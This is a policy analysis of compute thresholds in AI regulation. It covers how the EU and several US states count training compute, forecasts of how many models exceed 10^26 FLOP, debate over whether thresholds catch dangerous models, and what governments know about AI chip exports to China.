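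Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. If another developer spent 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training a model, reinforcement learning in the same proportion would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^26, pushing it over the American threshold of 10^26. In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

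The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train reward models, which score the attempts. Its guidelines don't specifically address the compute used to run these models or to generate the attempts, although the general rule seems to include both.

**Synthetic data.** If a developer has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best 10 for training, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case.

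The first section described a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and 3 × 10^25 for preparing data. If the preparation consists of generating private synthetic data, the total under the EU's rules is 1.1 × 10^26, but the main run alone would exceed the EU's much lower threshold. Whether to count the compute used to generate the data matters in California, New York and Illinois, where the laws don't mention synthetic data. They list what the total "shall include" without saying that the list is complete, so either including or excluding that compute is defensible.

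The Commission leaves publicly available synthetic data out of the compute total because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages developers to find methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of Behemoth, which Epoch AI estimates used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in training. Under the Commission's guidelines, none of that compute counts towards the smaller models' totals.

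Counting a large model's training compute toward the total of a small model distilled from it would put even tiny models over the threshold, which would be hard to justify for a model that runs on a phone. Leaving it out means that a small model can inherit abilities from a large one while its own total stays low. New York's legislature first chose a definition that covered some models distilled from a frontier model, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The final version has no such clause and follows California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

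In the EU, all the compute a developer uses on its own model from the start of pre-training counts toward the threshold, including fine-tuning after release, so a model can cross the threshold months after it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model usually takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold.

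The state laws are less clear about such companies. The total includes compute used for changes to "a preceding foundation model", which could mean that a company must also count the compute used to train the model it modifies. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, which suggests that only the company's own compute counts. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

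The Commission excludes experiments from a model's training-compute total if they help only because people learn from them. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a model's legal total can be a small part of the compute its developer used to create it. It is less clear whether the total includes steps discarded when a run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from an earlier copy. Those steps did not contribute to the final model, but the developer may struggle to separate them in its records.

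The Commission lets developers report a total accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. A 30% margin is still far more precise than most outside estimates. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two figures, one based on chips and one on parameters and data, so that a large difference would reveal a mistake or a false report.

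### Forecasts and the present count

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would cross the thresholds. Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives ranges based on a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
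| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | By 2026 | 10 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | By 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide this compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI instead extends the trend in the size of the largest training run, then uses past data to estimate how many other models will come close to that size.

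The forecasts agree fairly well. If the number of models above 10^26 grew steadily between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. But both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so any gaps in it affect them both.

Neither forecast can be checked properly, because the count of models is out of date. A 2026 Crowell & Moring note on the Illinois law puts the number of models above 10^26 at "a handful". Taken literally, that is well below the 30 or so that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2027, and probably below the 10 it projected for the start of 2026.

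Developers' chip counts suggest that "a handful" is too low. A tenth of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days, at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. SpaceXAI, which has the smallest fleet of the five developers discussed earlier, would need about 48 days with a tenth of its chips. This shows only that the developers could have trained models above the threshold, but it would be surprising if companies with so much compute had kept most of their flagship models below it.

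The comparison also depends on how models are counted. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. The EU likewise treats later versions by the same developer as part of the same model. California, however, requires a new public report for a "substantially modified version", so the number of reports there could be much higher than Epoch AI's count of models.

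### Models that nobody outside has seen

A public count can include only models the public knows about. Epoch AI leaves out models developers never reveal, and Kumar and Manning forecast only released ones. A company might train a very large model to generate data, teach smaller models or help its own researchers, and never sell access to it. The count would then include the smaller models but miss the largest one.

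An unreleased model can still be subject to the law. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it makes the model available to others. In the EU, a developer planning to sell a model may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, but it doesn't have to notify the public.

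Unreleased models are a particular problem for proposals to raise the thresholds over time. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they think the current one already covers too many older models, and they would rather focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also discuss a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule like this would cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

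Grok-3 was the largest known run in mid-2025, so the moving threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models on Epoch AI's list had estimates above that. If another company had secretly trained a model with ten times Grok-3's compute, the correct threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^26, and no model on the list would have exceeded it.

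## Do the thresholds catch the riskiest models?

Nobody knows how many of the most dangerous AI models are above the legal compute thresholds. More training compute usually makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But developers and outside testers mostly examine the largest models, so a dangerous model below the thresholds could easily go unnoticed. No one has measured how often that happens.

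A threshold can fail by missing dangerous models or by catching harmless ones, and researchers could measure both errors. The "share caught" is the percentage of dangerous models that are above the threshold. The "hit rate" is the percentage of models above the threshold that are dangerous. If the hit rate is low, developers and regulators spend most of their effort on harmless models. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the share caught, but it will usually reduce the hit rate, because most of the smaller models it adds will be harmless.

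*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, notes that people differ on whether they would rather accept more needless audits or more missed models. That choice is political, but it would be easier if the rates of both errors were known.

### What counts as a dangerous model

Estimating both rates requires a measure of danger that most people accept and that testers can apply equally to large and small models. The main candidates are capability tests, incident records and expert ratings.

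Capability tests check whether a model knows or can do things that would help an attacker. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a leading model that scored 43.8% on a troubleshooting test, compared with 22.1% for experts. But a written test doesn't show that the model could help a novice succeed in a real laboratory. Scores can also be too high because the questions resemble the model's training data. Worse, a model can pass some tests of biological models using simple statistics such as the length of a genetic sequence.

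A model can also be dangerous in one respect and fairly safe in another. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial language models on chemical and biological misuse, measuring what each model knew, how well its defences worked and how harmful its answers were when it responded. Models with similar knowledge had very different defences, and models with better defences didn't always give less harmful answers when those defences failed. In some cases the provider's filters, rather than the model, silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. Ranking models by knowledge would therefore give a different order from ranking them by expected harm, and a threshold could match one ranking well and the other badly.

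Tests also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this as an argument for compute thresholds, since a limit on compute doesn't require anyone to predict how a model will fail.

Incident records document actual harm, but Puri (2026) points out in *Small models, big threats* that reports of AI-assisted attacks rarely name the model. A popular model will also be involved in more incidents than an equally dangerous one with few users. Ideally, the records will never include the catastrophes that thresholds are meant to prevent.

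Expert ratings can cover dangers that no test or incident has revealed yet, but experts may judge a model partly by its size. A study comparing their ratings with training compute would then find a strong link between danger and compute partly because the experts had assumed one.

The answer can depend heavily on the choice of measure. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that compute thresholds give more weight to what inspectors can count in a data centre than to how people use a system. It predicts that some harmful systems will fall below the threshold and that some large models with no connection to weapons will fall above it.

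### The models nobody tests

Even a perfect test would give misleading results if testers used it mainly on large models. EU law adds to this imbalance because it usually requires testing only for models above its threshold.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 440 models, 40 of them above the line:

| | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 40 | 400 |
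| Tested | 40 | 20 |
| Found to be dangerous | 12 | 1 |

The hit rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The share caught is 12 out of 13, or 92%, only if all 380 untested models are harmless.

If testers chose the 20 smaller models at random, finding one dangerous model suggests that about 5% of all the smaller models are dangerous, or 20 of them. The threshold would then catch 12 of 32 dangerous models, or 38%. But because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 25%. At that rate, 100 dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and it would catch only 12 of 112, or 11%. The results are therefore compatible both with a threshold that catches nearly all dangerous models and with one that misses almost 90% of them.

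If the 20 models were not a random sample, even the 11% floor no longer holds. All 380 untested models could in principle be dangerous, and the threshold would then catch only 12 out of 393, or 3%. That is very unlikely, but the selection could easily bias the result in either direction. Testers who pick small models that look suspicious will overestimate the share of dangerous models below the threshold, while those who pick models from well-known companies with good safeguards will probably underestimate it.

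The example also counts every dangerous model equally. A threshold that catches a minority of dangerous models might still cover most of the harm if those models are much more capable or have many more users.

### The dispute of 2024

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of thresholds. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use them as an "initial filter", but admit that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

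Heim and Koessler prefer compute anyway, mainly because it is practical. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level mostly affects companies that can afford the tests. Regulators in other fields already use simple filters. For example, the EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

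Under this scheme, a model that crosses the compute threshold is reported and tested, perhaps with some temporary precautions. The test results, rather than the compute figure, then determine which lasting safeguards it needs. It is acceptable if many of the flagged models are harmless, because they only go through some unnecessary tests. But the threshold has to catch most of the dangerous models, because no later test will find the ones it misses. The case for thresholds therefore depends mostly on the share of dangerous models they catch, which is harder to measure than the share of flagged models that are dangerous.

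Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, which many start-ups couldn't afford. It also gives thresholds the narrower purpose of catching a dangerous ability when it first appears, so it matters most that the first model with the ability is above the threshold, even if later ones are not. This purpose is much easier to defend, since the most capable language models have generally been among those trained with the most compute. But it leaves open what to do once the ability spreads to smaller models.

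The main critic is Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when writing *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker expects thresholds to miss dangerous models because better data, training methods and model designs increasingly make up for having less compute. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also objects that thresholds count two models with the same training compute as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. No law gives a reason for setting its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than somewhere else. Hooker doubts that anyone could justify a particular number, because researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at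 which scale.

The examples of small models beating large ones are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare parameters instead of training compute. A small model can use as much compute as a large one if its developer trains it on more data. By the formula in the previous section, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion. Aya and BLOOM are also far below the legal thresholds, so comparing them can't show whether models just below a threshold are as dangerous as models well above it.

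Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based partly on Hooker's essay, compares compute with birth weight. Doctors can use a fixed threshold for low birth weight because its link to harm is direct and well documented, unlike the link between compute and harm. The comparison is fair, though Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in how laws select them.

Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than their conclusions suggest, since none of them would judge a model by compute alone. Hooker would combine compute with other measures in a risk index and give extra scrutiny to the top 5% to 10% of models each year, which would be 22 to 44 of the 440 models above. A percentile keeps the regulator's workload predictable, but it doesn't adjust to the number of dangerous models. It would still select at least 22 models in a year when none were dangerous, and it would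 miss at least 56 in a year when 100 were. If the index included danger tests, someone would also have to test every model before ranking them, an expense that a compute filter avoids.

Both papers cite the same estimate, that improvements made after a model's main training run can help as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Hooker sees this as a reason to distrust thresholds. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. They also expect such improvements to help large models, so that small models rarely overtake models trained with far more compute.

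### Reasoning models

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually added only about 1%. Reasoning models, which appeared soon after both papers, weakened the case for this advice. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind later compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

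Some of the improvement came from letting the model work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging rules set no obligations based on the compute a model uses to answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that normally requires 10^26 FLOP of training might require only 10^24 if the model can reason at length and make many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but such a model would use only a tenth of the training compute needed to reach even the EU threshold.

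Longer reasoning also makes it harder to define a dangerous model. A model might fail to help an attacker when it has a minute to answer but succeed when it has a day, so any measured error rate would apply only to the amount of computing that testers allowed for each answer.

There is still a case for using the thresholds as a filter despite these results. The companies with the largest models can also use the new training methods and the most compute to generate answers, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. If so, the first model with a dangerous ability will probably still be above the threshold. But training compute could become a worse guide to which models are the most advanced.

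Hooker's argument about prediction is also somewhat weaker now. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted simple formulas to small training runs and used them to predict how larger runs would score on benchmarks. The best formulas had low average errors across a wide range of cut-offs between small and large runs. But the highest cut-off was 5 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/200 of the EU threshold, and a formula that predicts ordinary benchmark scores may not predict danger.

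### Small models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls rising training efficiency the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 about two years later, and would soon appear in models below every current threshold. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if the models below them remain non-dangerous. That may be true when lawmakers set a threshold and stop being true a few years later.

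Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise the compute threshold over time as well as to lower it. As chips become cheaper, more small companies will train models above a fixed threshold. Tests may also show that models just above it pose little risk.

Puri, a researcher at RAND, tried to measure how far dangerous abilities have already spread to small models. Among more than 5,000 open models scored on six benchmarks, the model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in the year to around May 2025. Puri then took real cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and similar harms, and estimated how much computing an AI version of each would need. By these estimates, nearly all the AI versions could run on consumer hardware, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Such a model would reach the EU threshold only if its developer trained it on more than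 55 trillion tokens, about 3.5 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

The study is incomplete evidence against thresholds. It measures model size and the compute needed to run models, rather than training compute, which may have fallen more slowly. Puri also acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models this small are good enough to carry out the campaigns. There is some evidence that they are, since one experiment Puri cites found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

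A bigger problem is that thresholds may not be meant for these harms. If "dangerous" includes the ability to help with fraud and disinformation, thresholds probably catch a very small share of dangerous models, since so many small models would qualify. Tightening compute limits wouldn't help much. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems, takes more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to address large-scale harm and other laws to deal with how people use AI. By that standard, the study shows that thresholds leave a large set of harms unaddressed, but not that they fail at their intended purpose.

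Some evidence also suggests that danger increases with model size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that, in two families of open models, removing safeguards increased an approximate measure of danger more in larger models.

### Biological models

Specialised biological models are probably the hardest to cover with a general threshold. Some perform a single task, such as predicting protein structure. Heim and Koessler report that these tools need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. The most capable tool in its field could therefore be far below 10^25 FLOP.

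The 2023 US executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU and state thresholds in the previous section have no equivalent. Hooker thinks the separate threshold may have been too low, because the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold and she saw no sign that it was clearly riskier than earlier models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for such tools, since the quality of the data matters much more. A threshold low enough to cover them would also apply to a large number of developers.

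Neither argument includes an error rate. Estimating one would require reliable tests of whether biological models are dangerous, but models can pass some of the existing tests using simple statistics. Without better tests, nobody can say whether xTrimoPGLM was a false alarm.

### What experts think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. The scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement.

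| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should depend on capabilities | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

On average, the experts accepted compute as a filter but not as a final judgement, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position. But the statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute divided them more than any other statement. Sectors also differed widely on whether compute should be used to identify systems for scrutiny. Respondents from private companies averaged −0.17, slightly against, while everyone else averaged 0.79. People in industry may know more about the limits of compute as a measure,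 or they may dislike rules that would apply to their employers.

The experts preferred capability thresholds, but they also agreed (average 1.21) that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and check. The survey is also old for this field. The experts answered in September and October 2024, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, so their answers can't reflect most of the later evidence.

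More recent work hasn't settled the question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against using compute alone, noting that it doesn't measure how widely people use a model, and says compute may work best as a cheap first screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus on compute thresholds in the scientific literature.

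### Other ways to choose which models to check

Most of the alternatives would use other measures alongside compute or at a later stage. Each would change which models the law misses.

| What triggers extra scrutiny | What it could catch that compute misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Small models with dangerous abilities | Someone has to test the small models first |
| Expected harm | Models that are dangerous because of how people can use them | The probabilities are very uncertain |
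| Number of users | Small models that many people rely on | Nobody knows the number before release |
| Size of the company | Small or unreleased models from large developers | Misses small developers |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) combines several measures and puts each model in the highest risk tier that any of them indicates, so high training compute can raise a model's tier but low compute can't lower it. Tests of dangerous capabilities count most at the boundary between the second and third tiers. Compared with compute alone, a rule like this can only increase the share of risky models caught, though it will also produce more false alarms. The improvement depends on someone testing the small models, and Transformer warns that testing every model is expensive.

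*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for misuse on expected harm. Researchers would describe possible attacks, estimate the harm that would occur without AI, and use indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much a model adds. For example, if a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 0.01 percentage points, it would add one expected death a year. Expected harm is closer than compute to what regulators care about, but a tenfold error in the estimated increase in probability would be easy to make and hard to detect.

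Epoch AI suggests that governments could also regulate whole organisations. A law could cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and apply to all of its models. Regulators could then worry less about which computation belongs to which model, and the law would cover a small model distilled from a large one if the same company made both. California's revenue test partly follows this approach. But such a law would still not cover a small laboratory with a dangerous biological tool.

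Any published threshold, whether in FLOP or dollars, gives some developers a reason to stay just below it. Capability tests can help regulators notice when a threshold no longer catches the riskiest models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using these tests to adjust the compute threshold over time, which keeps the advantages of a filter that is easy to apply. For that to work, regulators would also have to test some models below the threshold.

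### A random sample from both sides of the line

Measuring the two error rates would require a dataset that links each model's training compute to its results on standard danger tests and to any incidents involving it. The models should be a random sample from above and below the threshold. Testers would have to give every model the same tests and the same amount of computing per answer. They should also record results with and without safeguards, since users can remove the safeguards from open models.

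The sample below the line has to be fairly large, because dangerous models are probably rare there. In the example above, suppose testers examined 100 of the 400 smaller models and found 5 dangerous ones. The share caught would then be between about 20% and 65%, which is much narrower than 11% to 92% but still a wide range. Testers could get a more precise estimate from the same number of tests by choosing more biological models and more models just below the line, where they expect most of the danger, and then weighting the results to correct for this.

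Repeating the tests each year would show whether models below the threshold are gaining dangerous abilities, and how fast. The incident data would take longer to become useful, but it would help check the tests. If models that tested as dangerous caused no more harm than other models with similar numbers of users and similar safeguards, regulators would have reason to doubt the tests before moving the threshold.

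## What do governments already know that the public does not?

US officials know which AI chips they have licensed for China and can find out how many have shipped. The European Commission can obtain the training compute of the largest models sold in the EU. Neither has to publish this information. But no government appears to have a full record of who holds the world's AI chips, so secrecy isn't the only reason the public lacks one.

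Companies have some information that the public lacks and that officials could demand. Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Commerce Department obtain "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the export controls. The department could presumably ask Nvidia for a list of every large buyer, though there is no public sign that it has.

### The US reporting scheme that ended in 2025

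The US government came closest to having a register of AI compute under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to describe the training they were doing or planning, their security measures and their safety test results. Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

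On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced AI models (Federal Register, 2024). In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports. A company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above a set speed, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions on topics including training plans, security, and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS would not have been required to ask for an exact training compute figure, but it could have done so.

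BIS could not have calculated the total number of chips from these reports. Companies would have had to report only clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. A company with 20 separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would have had 800,000 H100s and no cluster to report. A cluster just below the limit could also have trained a model above 10^26 operations in about two months, at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. BIS would have learned of that run from the developer, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster. The proposal covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and people in the United States, so it would have revealed almost nothing about compute in China.

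President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal.

BIS presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act, under which BIS collected them, forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The answers would be of limited use now, since they describe companies' plans from almost three years ago. It isn't clear how much BIS learned even then. Its September proposal put the number of companies above the reporting limits at "between zero and 15", a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. BIS may have kept the range vague to protect the companies' answers.

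### Export licence records

Officials have much better records of licensed chip sales to China than the public does. An exporter's license application has to identify the goods and the buyer, and BIS keeps the application and its decision. US law keeps both these records and evidence from investigations confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

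Congress can still obtain these confidential records, because the chair and the most senior minority-party member of a relevant committee can each demand any of them. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats in the minority, used this right to request records on AI chip sales to China, according to Meeks's office. A committee can publish confidential records only if the full committee decides that keeping them secret is contrary to the national interest.

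On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence data on about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for China. The committee called it the most detailed disclosure in the law's history, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Outsiders could then calculate, for example, that 31% of the approved chips were for four companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

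The release also showed the limits of licence records, which contain exporters' claims about buyers that officials still have to check. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Yet Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman suspects are fronts for smuggling. The New York Times reported that both had empty offices.

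U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) now requires Commerce to report some of these records to two congressional committees each year. The report must give the applicant, buyer, item, estimated value and decision for each application, and the date, place and result of each end-use check, in which officials verify how a buyer is using the goods. Commerce must leave out anything that could jeopardise an ongoing investigation, and only the combined statistics may be made public. Export Compliance Daily (2025) gave August 2026 as the deadline for the first report. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request all of this, so the law only makes delivery automatic.

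The yearly report covers only buyers on the Entity List or a similar list of military buyers, in countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter applying to sell H200s to China under the new policy must confirm that the deal involves no such buyer. Correctly approved H200 sales, the chip sales that matter most here, should therefore also be absent from the report and its public statistics.

### What the H200 licences added

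The H200 policy gave officials some of the numbers that outsiders have to estimate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to sell H200s or similar chips to China must include:

- the number of chips of that model shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States
- evidence that total exports of the model to China will stay at or below half of American sales, measured by processing performance
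- data showing that the exports won't delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers
- a list of customers who will use the chips remotely from China or seven other places, or whose parent company is based there
- the buyer's physical security measures and its procedures for checking customers

An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must send BIS the results before the chips leave. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so licensed chips should pass through American customs even if a Taiwanese factory made them.

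The first item is a count that Epoch AI has to estimate from Nvidia's revenue and assumed prices. BIS now has the official number for the H200, at least up to the latest application, but doesn't have to publish it. The policy doesn't produce the same count for the newer Blackwell chips, because Nvidia can't sell them to China.

Judging by the published licence data, the cap alone would probably have ruled out many of the applications. If BIS applied the cap to all 880,000 approved chips, American customers must already have received at least 1.76 million chips of the same models. Exporting all 3.4 million chips in the applications would have required 6.8 million in the United States. Nvidia's estimated revenue from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, corresponds to only 4.2 to 5 million chips. This comparison is rough because some applications were for AMD chips and some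 may have overlapped.

Officials also seem to track actual deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14 that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" so far, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Some chips had therefore shipped before August, the month press reports gave for the first deliveries. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's statement also covered Hong Kong. If his statement was accurate, either the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong arrived later or without BIS's knowledge, or the report of the stockpile is wrong.

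The November rule on data centres abroad will give BIS more records by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, sales to American companies there can be exempt, but the exporter then has to report them. BIS should learn about many of the chips that American cloud companies send to Southeast Asia from now on, but not about all those already there.

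### What developers must tell the European Commission

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's training compute and give that information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard documentation form with a field for the figure. Developers that haven't signed the Code must still keep the information.

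A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should notify the Commission when it commits resources to pre-training. They also want the Commission to clarify how certain a developer must be that a model will exceed the threshold.

The Commission must keep business secrets confidential. The Act provides for a public list of models classed as posing systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to state their compute.

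Through these duties, the Commission learns only what developers disclose, and it could have trouble spotting a false or missing notification. Besides the double calculation described earlier, Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. The Commission can't easily monitor clusters with its current data, because the AI Act doesn't require developers to report how many chips they hold.

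The EU's database on data-centre energy use doesn't provide that number either. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report their energy use and installed power every year, and the public sees only combined totals. The reports don't list AI chips. Officials could estimate the number of chips from the power figures, but they would have to guess how much of the equipment is for AI, and their estimate would depend on which chips they assumed, as Epoch AI's does.

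### The American state laws

None of the three state laws appears to require developers to report training compute or chip holdings.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California officials may therefore learn about a powerful model before the public knows it exists, but the summary doesn't have to include how much compute went into the model. Developers publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models, but the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

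New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and the ownership statement described earlier. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might see a developer's compute records while checking that the developer follows its safety framework, but that wouldn't make the figures public.

Publication of a frontier-model report in California is weak evidence that the model's training used more than 10^26 operations, because a cautious developer might also publish one for a model just below that threshold.

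### What officials seem to know about smuggling and Huawei

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced in April that the CIA, the National Security Agency and two government departments had given members a classified briefing on the effects of export controls. Afterwards, the chairmen of two House committees said the controls had strengthened the American lead, and accused China of smuggling and of using American technology remotely. This shows that secret assessments exist, but it is much weaker evidence that the controls worked, because both chairmen want stricter controls and their statement gave no figures.

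Officials' public record on Huawei isn't reassuring. In 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's current central estimate for Huawei alone. The department may have left out chips that Huawei assembled from Taiwanese silicon, or Epoch AI's figure may be too high. But if American intelligence had a reliable count of Huawei's output, either the official forecast didn't reflect it or the count was very different from what outsiders now believe.

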